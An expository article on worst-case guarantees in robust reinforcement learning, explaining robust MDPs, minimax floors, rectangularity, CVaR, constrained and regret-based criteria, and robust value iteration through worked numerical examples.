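# Worst-case guarantees in robust reinforcement learning: what a game-value floor on return does and does not promise

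## What is a worst-case floor on return, and which game does it come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a reward signal. Robust reinforcement learning addresses cases where the agent's actual environment differs from the one its designers modelled or trained it in. The designers specify a set of possible environments and look for the way of acting whose expected reward is highest in the worst environment in that set. That expected reward is a floor because an agent that acts this way can expect at least as much in any environment in the set. The mathematics comes from game theory, which treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the environment and wants the agent to do badly.

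### Decision processes with uncertain transitions

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a starting state or a distribution over starting states. At each step, the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what the agent has observed so far. It may use the whole history or only the current state.

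The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process simply stops at each step and pays nothing more, which is how MDPs began in the 1950s, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return:

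R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The average here runs over two sources of chance, the policy's own randomness and the environment's.

Ordinary planning takes P as known. In practice P is estimated from data, and the single best estimate is called the nominal model. Planners commonly ignore the error in that estimate. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) argued that the optimal policy is quite sensitive to this error and that ignoring it can seriously degrade performance. He borrowed a distinction from decision analysis between uncertainty, which is randomness with known odds, as with a fair die, and ambiguity, which is not knowing the odds, as with a die that may be loaded. An ordinary MDP represents uncertainty but not ambiguity.

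A robust MDP replaces the single P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a set of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. A simple choice is every P whose entries lie within ε of the estimated ones. How wide to make the set and whether it contains the true P are separate problems. More generally, a perturbation family is any stated set of environments or disturbances over which someone claims a guarantee, and an uncertainty set is the perturbation family of a robust MDP.

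Each policy now has a worst-case return, the lowest expected return it can get over the family:

W(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

The robust objective is to find the policy for which this number is highest:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

The result of that maximisation is the robust value. (Strictly, "max" and "min" should be "sup" and "inf", because an infinite set may have no largest or smallest element.) The minimum is over environments, not episodes, so both quantities are still averages over the randomness within an environment.

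### A delivery robot

A robot has to carry a parcel across a site by one of two routes. The short route earns 10 and the long route earns 6 if the robot gets through, and either route earns −20 if it fails. This MDP has one state in which the robot has a choice, two actions, and one transition, so the discount factor has no effect.

If the short route fails with probability p, its expected return is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. By the same calculation, the long route's expected return is 6 − 26q, where q is its failure probability. In the nominal model, p is 0.05 and q is 0.02, so the short route has an expected return of 8.5 and the long route 5.48. A planner who trusts the nominal model therefore takes the short route.

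Now suppose the operator knows only that the failure probability is at most 0.2 on the short route and at most 0.05 on the long one. At those limits, the short route is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the long route is worth 6 − 1.3 = 4.7. The robust planner therefore takes the long route, which has a floor of 4.7.

| Route | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.5 | 4 |
| Long | 5.48 | 4.7 |

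The short route has the higher expected return over most of the family. Even with the long route at its nominal 5.48, the short route's failure probability has to exceed 0.15, three times the estimate, before the long route does better. The robust planner does not take this into account, because its objective contains no probabilities over the members of 𝒫. It scores each route by the worst environment in the set, even if that environment is at the edge of the set and the operator thinks it is very unlikely.

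### Nature as the opponent

Treating ignorance as an opponent is a much older idea than reinforcement learning. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 concerned actual opponents in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald made nature the second player. Nature picks the true probability distribution, the experimenter picks a rule for turning observations into decisions, and the experimenter incurs the expected loss, which Wald called the risk. A minimax rule makes the largest risk over all the distributions as small as possible. Changing the sign, so that losses become rewards, gives the robust objective.

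Wald dated his first study of minimax solutions to 1939 and his recognition of the link to games to 1945. A biographical account on the University of St Andrews site reports a difference of opinion over how much the early work owed to von Neumann. Wald acknowledged that the analogy with games is weak in one respect, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" anybody's risk. But because the experimenter doesn't know nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature were hostile. This is a reason for caution, not a prediction that the worst case will occur. The floor holds whether or not nature is hostile, since a policy that gets at least 4.7 against a malicious choice from the family also gets at least 4.7 against an indifferent one.

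In Wald's game, nature makes one choice. Shapley (1953) extended this to a sequence of moves in *Stochastic Games*. In a stochastic game, two players act in each state, and their joint choice determines the reward and the probability of each next state. An MDP is the special case where the second player has nothing to choose. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Shapley gave the first proof that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

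Robust MDPs proper go back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded by linear constraints. Iyengar objected that they and their successors never discussed where the polytope should come from, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving an ordinary MDP. The subject became a field in 2005 with the journal version of his report, Iyengar (2005), and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Both papers built uncertainty sets from statistical confidence or likelihood regions and found sets for which the robust problem takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary one. They reached these results independently, though Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with having the computational results first.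 On a path-planning problem, Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical optimum, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

The order of moves differs between these games. In Wald's formal game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Iyengar describes the robust MDP as a game in which the decision maker chooses a policy, and the adversary observes it and then chooses the worst transition probabilities for that policy. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, call their version a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. The agent is the leader, so a floor computed this way already allows for an adversary that knows the agent's policy.

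### When the adversary can disturb only one route

In the robot problem so far, the adversary sets the two failure probabilities independently. This kind of independence is called rectangularity. Under Iyengar's form of it, the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others, and an agent never needs to randomise. For example, if both of the robot's routes are at their worst, taking the short route with probability x gives an expected return of 4x + 4.7(1 − x), which is highest when x is zero.

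Suppose instead that the adversary can disturb only one route at a time. Perhaps the hazard is a single work crew that can block one road but not both. The adversary can raise the short route's failure probability to 0.2 and leave the long route at 0.02, or raise the long route's to 0.05 and leave the short route at 0.05. (It could also do less than this, but that would only help the robot.)

| Policy | Short route disturbed | Long route disturbed | Worst-case return |
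|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Always long | 5.48 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Short with probability 0.148 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Among policies that don't randomise, the best floor is still 4.7. The randomised policy in the last row does better. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, it expects 5.48 − 1.48x when the adversary disturbs the short route and 4.7 + 3.8x when the adversary disturbs the long one. The floor is the smaller of the two. Since the first falls with x and the second rises, the floor is highest where they are equal, at x = 0.78/5.28, or about 0.148. Taking the short route about one time in seven therefore raises the floor by more than half a point, to about 5.26.

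The gain depends on what the adversary can see. It knows the policy, including the probability 0.148, but must place its disturbance without seeing the result of the robot's random draw. If it could instead watch the robot set off and then block the road it had taken, the return would be 4 on the short route and 4.7 on the long one. The randomised policy would then have a worst-case return of about 4.60, less than the 4.7 from always going long. A claimed floor for a randomised policy must therefore specify whether the adversary acts before or after it sees the draw, and the floor is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

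A floor of 5.26 is the best possible because the adversary can randomise too. If it disturbs the short route with probability 0.72 and the long route with probability 0.28, the average failure probability is about 0.158 on the short route and 0.028 on the long route, and both routes are worth 5.26. The robot therefore cannot average more than 5.26 against this mixture. A policy's worst-case return over the family cannot exceed its average over a mixture of the family's members, so no policy can have a worst-case return above 5.26 either. The two randomised strategies form an equilibrium, and 5.26 is its value. Wald would have called the adversary's mixture a least favourable prior, meaning the beliefs about nature under which the best response has the lowest expected return. He showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax rule is also optimal for somebody who holds those beliefs.

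The equilibrium value is also a baseline for measuring other policies. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst-case return falls short of that value. In the single-disturbance game, exploitability is 0.56 for always going long and 1.26 for always going short.

### Max-min, min-max, and which of them a floor needs

The robust objective has the agent commit first. With the order reversed, the adversary commits to an environment and the agent then picks its best response to it. The two orders give two numbers:

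max over π of min over P of R(π, P), and min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

The highest worst-case return of any policy can never exceed the lowest best-response return of any environment, so neither player is worse off moving second. For any policy π and any environment P in the family, the worst-case return of π is at most R(π, P), because P is one of the environments included in the minimum. R(π, P) is at most the best return that any policy gets in P, because π is one of the policies included in the maximum. Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the policy with the highest worst case and the environment with the lowest best response.

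Max-min and min-max can differ. In the single-disturbance game without randomisation on either side, max-min is 4.7 and min-max is 5.48. Min-max is higher because the adversary has to commit openly to one disturbance. Its best choice is to hit the short route, and the robot then takes the long one. If both sides can randomise, both values are 5.26. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that the two values are equal under randomisation whenever both players have finitely many strategies. Nilim and El Ghaoui's "perfect duality" is a result of the same type for their robust MDPs, and Bäuerle and Glauner prove that the order of max and min can be swapped in their setting if the states lie on the real line and some convexity conditions hold.

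With infinitely many strategies, max-min and min-max can differ even when the players randomise. In an example of Wald's, two players each name a positive whole number and the higher number wins 1 from the lower. Whatever distribution the first player announces, the second can name a number large enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. So max-min is −1, min-max is +1, and there is no equilibrium. Wald cared about equality because it makes play stable. If the two values are equal and both players use minimax strategies, neither can gain by finding out what the other is doing, whereas at least one can if the values differ.

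A floor requires none of this. If W(π) is the worst-case return of a policy π, then by definition R(π, P) ≥ W(π) for every P in the family, whether or not anyone has solved the adversary's side of the game or shown that it has a solution. An example that Grand-Clément uses to show that memory can help also illustrates this. A machine has two buttons. Under one wiring, the first button leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the second to a state that gives 0; under the other wiring, the reverse is true. After either state, the machine returns to the start. The adversary picks one of the two wirings at the outset and cannot change it. The agent can press a button at random, learn from the result which button is good, and press that one from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy earns about 4.29 under either wiring, against 2.37 for the best policy without memory. No policy can guarantee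 more than 4.29, since the first press is a blind guess, but an agent told the wiring in advance would earn 4.74. If the adversary must choose a single wiring without randomizing, max-min is therefore 4.29 and min-max is 4.74, so the game has no equilibrium, but the policy still has a floor of 4.29.

The min-max side gives a ceiling, because no policy's worst-case return can exceed the best return achievable in any single environment of the family. If a designer has a policy with a floor of 4.7 and an environment where no policy can return more than 5.48, a better policy could raise the floor by at most 0.78. This helps the designer decide whether to keep searching, but knowing the ceiling or the value of the game doesn't raise the floor of the policy already in hand. The game's value of 5.26 is the floor for a robot that randomises in the right proportion. A robot that always goes short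 in the same game has a floor of 4, even if its operator has computed the equilibrium exactly.

Approximate solutions are good enough, however. Grand-Clément proves that with finitely many states and actions, some policy always attains the robust value, though it may have to depend on the whole history. In practice, an algorithm will usually stop a little short of that value. If a policy's worst-case return is within ε of the robust value, its floor is by definition within ε of the best possible one. For example, rounding the robot's 0.148 to 0.15 lowers the floor from 5.261 to 5.258.

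## What does the floor promise, and what does it leave open even when it holds?

A worst-case floor is a claim about one policy, one family of environments, one reward function and one starting distribution. A policy π has a floor of v if

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ≥ v for every P in 𝒫,

where the agent follows π, the transitions follow P, and the first state comes from a stated distribution p₀. Suppose the real environment is in 𝒫, so that the inequality is true where the agent works. (Environments outside 𝒫 are a separate problem.) Individual episodes can still end in disaster, and the inequality doesn't limit any harm that the reward leaves out.

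### A fixed environment and a fixed start

"Every P in 𝒫" covers environments whose transition probabilities stay fixed. In the two-button machine, an agent that learns which button is good has a floor of 4.29 when the adversary picks one wiring at the outset. If the wiring can change between presses, an adversary that knows the policy can swap the wires after the first press, and the agent then presses the bad button forever. Its expected return falls to 0.45, the expected reward from its first guess, even though each press still happens under a wiring from the family. An agent that presses at random every time has a floor of only 2.37, but keeps it even if the wiring changes before each press.

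A designer who expects such changes has to allow for them in the family. Grand-Clément describes how to do this when the adversary can choose again at each step after seeing the current state. If the family is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members, the designer can replace it with the smallest rectangular set that contains it and then treat the adversary's choice as fixed.

The starting distribution matters because an agent can hedge across starting states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. In state A, its best action pays 1 − p on average. In state B, it can take 0 for certain or gamble for an average of 2p − 1. The adversary picks p anywhere from 0 to 1, and the same p applies in both states. If the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, the best policy gambles half the time in B. Its expected return is then

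½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, because a low p hurts the agent in B but helps it in A. If the agent always starts in B, there is nothing to offset the low p. The same policy then has a worst-case return of −½, although the agent could have had 0 by never gambling. With a convex rectangular set, a single policy has the best floor from every start, but the floor itself still depends on where the agent starts.

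### How often can a delivery fail?

The delivery robot has a floor of 4.7 if it always takes the long route. At the highest failure probability in the family, 95% of deliveries earn 6 and 5% fail and earn −20, which averages 4.7. Each failed delivery ends 24.7 points below the floor, and the chance of at least one failure in twenty independent deliveries is about 64%.

The floor does put some limit on failures if returns have a known maximum M. Let c be any level below M, and let q be the chance that an episode's return is c or lower. Those episodes contribute at most c each to the mean, and the others contribute at most M each. So

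v ≤ E[return] ≤ qc + (1 − q)M = M − q(M − c),

which rearranges to

q ≤ (M − v)/(M − c).

This is Markov's inequality applied to the shortfall, M minus the return. For the long route, M is 6, v is 4.7 and c is −20, so the bound is 1.3/26, or 5%. The route reaches this bound because its only outcomes are M and c. The floor and the maximum alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy with only those two outcomes can always reach this one.

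The bound gets weaker as M rises. If the operator knows only that no delivery earns more than 10, the same floor allows 5.3/30, or about 18%, of deliveries to fail. For an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step with γ = 0.99, M is 100, and a floor of 90 allows one episode in ten to earn nothing. Without a maximum there is no bound, because rare, very large returns can offset any number of failures.

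Raising the floor doesn't necessarily make failures rarer either. When the adversary could disturb only one route, randomising between the routes raised the robot's floor from 4.7 to 5.26. But if the adversary disturbs the long route, both routes fail 5% of the time, so the randomised policy has the same worst-case failure rate as always taking the long route. The extra 0.56 comes entirely from the larger reward for a successful trip on the short route.

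### Optimising the tail instead

A designer who cares about bad episodes can replace the expected return with a risk measure, a score for the whole distribution of returns. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), roughly the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of planning a surgical path to an organ, where the shortest path may run too close to an artery.

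Under the robot's nominal model with α = 0.1, half of the worst tenth of deliveries on the short route fail and the other half earn 10, so the CVaR is −5. On the long route, a fifth of the worst tenth fail, and the CVaR is 0.8. An operator who trusts the nominal model completely but wants to protect the worst tenth of deliveries therefore also takes the long route.

CVaR is itself a worst-case expectation, the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α while keeping the total at 1. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the long route's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.2, which again gives a mean of 6 − 26 × 0.2 = 0.8. By the same arithmetic, the robot's floor is a poor measure of the tail. The uncertainty set lets the long route's failure probability rise from 0.02 to 0.05, a factor of 2.5, so the floor of 4.7 is also the mean of the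 worst 40% of deliveries under the nominal model.

Optimising CVaR is harder than optimising a mean because the best action can depend on past rewards. An agent that has already earned a lot may avoid the worst tenth of outcomes whatever it does next, while an agent with a bad start could still end up there. The usual remedy is to add a running total of rewards to the state. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the agent starts with a budget, subtracts each reward from it, and chooses its actions from the current state and the remaining budget. Standard backward induction then finds an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. But the budget can be any real number, so the state space becomes continuous, and Godbout and Durand note that researchers consider such methods inefficient in practice.

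In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation because it tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the budget. Many later papers built on it before Hau and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that it can choose the wrong policy. In one of their examples, the method computes a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0. Godbout and Durand prove that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error is optimistic, which is the wrong direction for a safety guarantee. They also construct an MDP where no single policy of this kind is optimal at every initial risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

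Designers can avoid these difficulties by applying the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total return. For CVaR, Grand-Clément shows that this gives a rectangular robust MDP where each transition probability can rise to 1/α times its nominal value. The result is no longer the CVaR of the return, and it can depend on when rewards arrive as well as on their total. It can also be far more pessimistic. With α = 0.1, an adversary that acts at each step can make a two-step path up to 100 times as likely, while the limit is 10 times under the CVaR of the total return.

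None of this protects against a wrong model unless the designer also takes the worst CVaR over 𝒫. At the highest failure probabilities in the robot's family, the CVaR at 10% is −7 on the long route and −20 on the short one. The long route's −7 is a floor on the mean return of its worst tenth of deliveries, and it describes those deliveries much better than 4.7 does.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

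The robot's reward measures only parcels delivered, so if the robot knocks down a pedestrian on the way and still delivers the parcel, it receives the full 6. The floor of 4.7 still holds however often this happens. Even when the reward penalizes harm, discounting can make the penalty's effect on the return very small. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 20 fifty steps into an episode lowers the return by only about 0.1.

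Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward helps, but the floor then applies to the combined total, and enough successful deliveries can pay for more harm. The alternative is to keep a separate safety score and require a minimum for it. This gives a robust constrained MDP:

max over π of min over P of R(π, P), subject to min over P of G(π, P) ≥ b.

Here G is the expected total safety score, such as the expected number of steps spent in safe states, and b is the minimum required. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives the general form, which allows several such constraints and takes a separate worst case for each. Each constraint applies to an average, so the safety score in a single episode can still fall below the required level, just as the return can fall below its floor.

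In an unconstrained robust MDP with a rectangular set, an agent can act optimally with a Markovian policy, which chooses each action from the current state and time step alone. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* that adding a constraint can make every Markovian policy suboptimal, even when the set is rectangular.

The example has two stages and requires an expected safety score of at least 1. In the first stage, the agent randomly receives either one point of reward or one point of safety, with nominal odds of 50–50. In the second stage, the agent chooses which kind of point to collect. An agent that remembers the first stage takes the kind it lacks, so every episode ends with one point of each, however the adversary changes the odds.

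A Markovian agent reaches the second stage in the same state either way, so it must choose safety with some fixed probability q. Suppose the adversary can shift the odds as far as 60–40 in either direction. In the worst environment for safety, the agent gets the first-stage safety point with probability 0.4, so q must be at least 0.6. In the worst environment for reward, it gets the first-stage reward point with probability 0.4 and then chooses reward with probability 0.4, so its worst-case reward is 0.8, compared with 1 for the agent with memory.

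The Markovian agent loses reward because it has to allow for two environments that can't both be real. Odds that are bad for safety are good for reward, but the problem takes the worst case of each separately. If the odds were known to be 50–50, q = 0.5 would give an average of one point each of reward and safety, and memory would not help.

The example also shows why a floor on a combined score is a poor substitute for a constraint. Reward plus safety is 2 in every episode, even if the agent never chooses safety. In ordinary constrained MDPs, solvers can multiply the safety score by a weight, add it to the reward and adjust the weight until the constraint holds. Ganguly and Ghosh point out that the duality result this approach relies on fails in the robust case.

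To address this, they add the remaining safety requirement to the state, much as CVaR methods add a running budget. They prove that policies based on the current state and this remainder are sufficient, and that their algorithm can get within ε of the best worst-case reward while violating the constraint by at most ε. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs |S||A|H⁵/ε² simulator samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the episode length. They argue that earlier work missed better policies by considering only Markovian ones. The policies in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, depend only on the current state.

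### Policies with the same floor

The robust objective ranks policies only by their worst-case return, so it can't separate policies whose worst cases are equal. Grand-Clément gives an example with two environments where the best possible floor is 1. One policy earns 1 in both environments, and another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Both are optimal by the robust criterion, though nobody would have a reason to choose the first policy.

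*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for breaking such ties. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment of the family and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The rule is to choose a best-effort policy among those with the highest possible floor, and the paper proves that one always exists.

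In the paper's two-state example, the agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. The first action succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where the adversary picks ξ between 0 and 0.5. If ξ = 0, the agent never leaves the starting state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is robust-optimal. If ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always choosing the second action returns about 6.2, while always choosing the first returns 4.5. Only the policy that always chooses the second action is best-effort.

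The algorithm first finds all the policies with the highest floor. If there is only one, it is best-effort. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps those with the highest return in the most favourable environment. If several still remain, it compares how fast their returns change as the environment moves between the worst and best cases.

Abate and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent sometimes slips and stays in place. The agent had two actions for each direction. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had a probability that might be lower but could never be higher, so both had the same worst case. PRISM, a standard program for analysing MDPs, tended to return whichever action came first in the model file. It chose the better action in 85–90% of states when that action came first and in 21–23% when it came second. With the tie-break, the figure was 100% in every test. Checking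 the most favourable environment less than doubled the running time, and comparing rates of change added less than 10% in a separate implementation.

This improvement does not lower the worst-case return, but it applies only to exact ties. A policy whose floor is 0.01 lower is still ineligible, even if its return is much higher everywhere else. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work. The tie-break changes nothing for the delivery robot, because only one policy in the original problem has a floor of 4.7.

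### Is the worst case too cautious?

A common complaint about robust MDPs is that they produce overly conservative policies. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. Because the wind doesn't depend on the drone's policy, they think planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

In the robot example, taking the long route raises the floor by 0.7 but lowers the nominal expected return by 3.02. Suppose the operator thinks that either the nominal model is right or both routes are at their worst. The long route then has the higher average return only if the operator gives the bad case a probability above 81%, and few operators would be that pessimistic.

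The floor is meant for an unknown wind and doesn't assume a hostile one. The 81% calculation needs a probability for the bad case, and the robust formulation is meant for operators who don't have a probability they can defend. Operators who do have one should use it. The complaint is still right that robustness means giving up some return, and a designer who includes environments that nobody considers plausible gives it up for no benefit.

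Some criteria fall between these positions. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), mention a percentile criterion that uses prior information and can be somewhat less pessimistic. They prefer minimax regret, which they apply when the designer is unsure of the reward function. A policy's regret in an environment is the best return any policy could get there minus the policy's own return. The minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over the family.

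| Policy | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 4 | 2 |
| Always long | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Short with probability 0.73 | 4.19 | 1.45 |

Minimax regret reverses the robot's choice, favouring the short route. The short route's largest regret is 2, when it fails 20% of the time and the long route never fails. The long route's largest regret is 5.3, when the short route never fails. Randomising between the routes lowers the largest regret further, to 1.45.

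Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), recommend minimax regret for settings such as medical decision making, where regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it. They compute regret with a step-by-step equation like those for ordinary MDPs, and their method is exact when the uncertainties are independent. For coupled uncertainties, they group actions into longer units called options, which lets the user get better solutions by using more computation. Rigter later included this work in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023).

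A bound on regret guarantees less than a floor when every option is bad. It guarantees a return within a certain distance of the best achievable, which may be very low. In the robot's family, the best achievable return can be as low as 4.7, so a maximum regret of 2 guarantees only 2.7 by itself, although the short route's actual floor is 4.

Regret also depends on options the agent would never take. If we add a third route that earns 12 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, with a completely unknown failure probability, its largest regret is 30, so a planner choosing a single route by minimax regret rejects it. But because the third route might have earned 12, the short route's largest regret rises to 8 and the long route's to 7.3. The planner therefore switches from the short route to the long one, even though their floors are still 4 and 4.7.

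## When can the floor be computed?

The delivery robot's floor takes a few lines of arithmetic because the robot chooses only once and the family has only two unknown numbers. In a longer problem, the adversary's choice in one state affects which other states the agent reaches, so a planner has to search for the worst environment across all the states at once. The difficulty of that search depends mainly on the shape of the uncertainty set.

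### Even a fixed policy can have a hard worst case

Some users only need to find the worst-case return of a policy that is already fixed. For example, *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) mentions a comparison of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening by their worst-case costs.

For a general uncertainty set, even this task is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of other problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that starts from a well-known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Such a cycle is a route along the graph's arrows that visits every point exactly once and then returns to its start.

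The proof turns each of the graph's n points into a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The agent starts at a point s₀ and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. The adversary picks the transition probabilities, but every move must follow an arrow, and the probabilities of the moves into each point must sum to 1, as must those of the moves out of it.

The adversary wants to keep the agent away from s₀ for as long as possible. The condition on incoming moves limits this, because it makes the process spend equal time at all the points it keeps visiting. The average gap between visits to s₀ is therefore at most n steps. If every gap is exactly n steps, the return is

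1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ).

Uneven gaps with the same average give the agent a higher return, because under discounting an early visit adds more than an equally late one takes away. So the adversary can bring the return down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the process always takes exactly n steps to come back. A Hamiltonian cycle meets this condition. Conversely, if a random choice of moves meets it, that choice is a mixture of deterministic ones, each of which must follow a Hamiltonian cycle. With four points and γ = 0.9, the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle if the worst-case return is 2.91 and has none if it is higher. A fast method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

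The problem is hard because the condition on incoming moves ties together the adversary's choices in different states. Without that condition, the adversary could choose separately in each state. If the graph has a loop that the agent can enter from s₀ and never leave, the adversary would then send the agent there, and the worst-case return would be 1. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because an agent in a known environment can also choose separately in each state, since its action in one doesn't restrict its actions in others.

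The policy with the highest floor may need to remember what has happened, as in the two-button machine example. Finding that policy is NP-hard in general, even when the family has only two environments.

### Two forms of rectangularity

Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. In Iyengar's form, (s,a)-rectangularity, each state and action has its own set 𝒫ₛₐ of possible next-state distributions, and every combination of choices from those sets belongs to the uncertainty set 𝒫. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) introduced a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, where the adversary chooses independently in each state but its choices for the actions within a state can depend on one another.

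Any two environments in the set can be combined into a third that follows the first in some states and the second in the rest. The set is s-rectangular if every environment built this way is also in it.

The robot's original family is (s,a)-rectangular because the two failure probabilities vary independently. If a single work crew can block only one of the two roads, the family is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular, since both roads start from the same state. If the crew could block either a road or a bridge several states later, but not both, the family would be neither s-rectangular nor (s,a)-rectangular.

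Designers usually start from estimated transition probabilities and let the adversary choose any probabilities within some distance of them. If each state-action pair has its own limit on that distance, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) instead give the adversary one budget per state to divide among that state's actions, which makes the set s-rectangular.

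### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value v(s) of a state is the highest expected return that the agent can get from there. The Bellman equation says that this equals the expected reward of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

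where the sum runs over next states s′. For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a probability π(s, a) for each action, and the adversary responds with one joint choice for the whole state:

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σ π(s, a)P(s, a, s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the sum now runs over both actions and next states.

Let Tv be the list of numbers that the right-hand side gives for a list of values v. A solution of the equation is a v with Tv = v. Exactly one exists, because T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two lists closer together.

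To see this, suppose v and w differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed p, the sums for v and w differ by at most γd, because each is an average of next-state values multiplied by γ. When the adversary minimises over p, the p that is worst under w gives a sum under v that is at most γd higher, so the minimum under v is at most γd above the minimum under w. Swapping v and w gives the same bound in the other direction. The maximum over actions preserves the bound for the same reason, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd in every state. Each application of T therefore multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ, whatever the starting values.

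Robust value iteration does exactly this:

1. Set every state's value to some starting number, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒫ₛₐ that gives the lowest expected reward plus discounted next value.
3. Set each state's new value to the result for its best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of the solution.
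5. In each state, choose the action that was best in the last sweep.

Consider a machine that earns 1 per step while it is running and nothing while it is broken. A running machine breaks down with a nominal probability of 0.1 per step, which the adversary can raise to 0.2. The operator can repair a broken machine in two ways. A careful repair succeeds with a known probability of 0.5. A fast repair succeeds with a nominal probability of 0.6, but the adversary can lower this to 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the values go as follows:

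| Sweep | Running | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 0.98 |
| Limit | 7.53 | 6.16 |

In sweep 2, for example, a running machine gets the value 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.72. The robust policy uses careful repairs and has a floor of 7.53 if the machine starts out running. Under the nominal model, fast repairs have a higher expected return than careful ones (8.77 against 8.59), but their floor is only 7.19. For ε = 0.01, a bound that Grand-Clément gives implies at most 70 sweeps.

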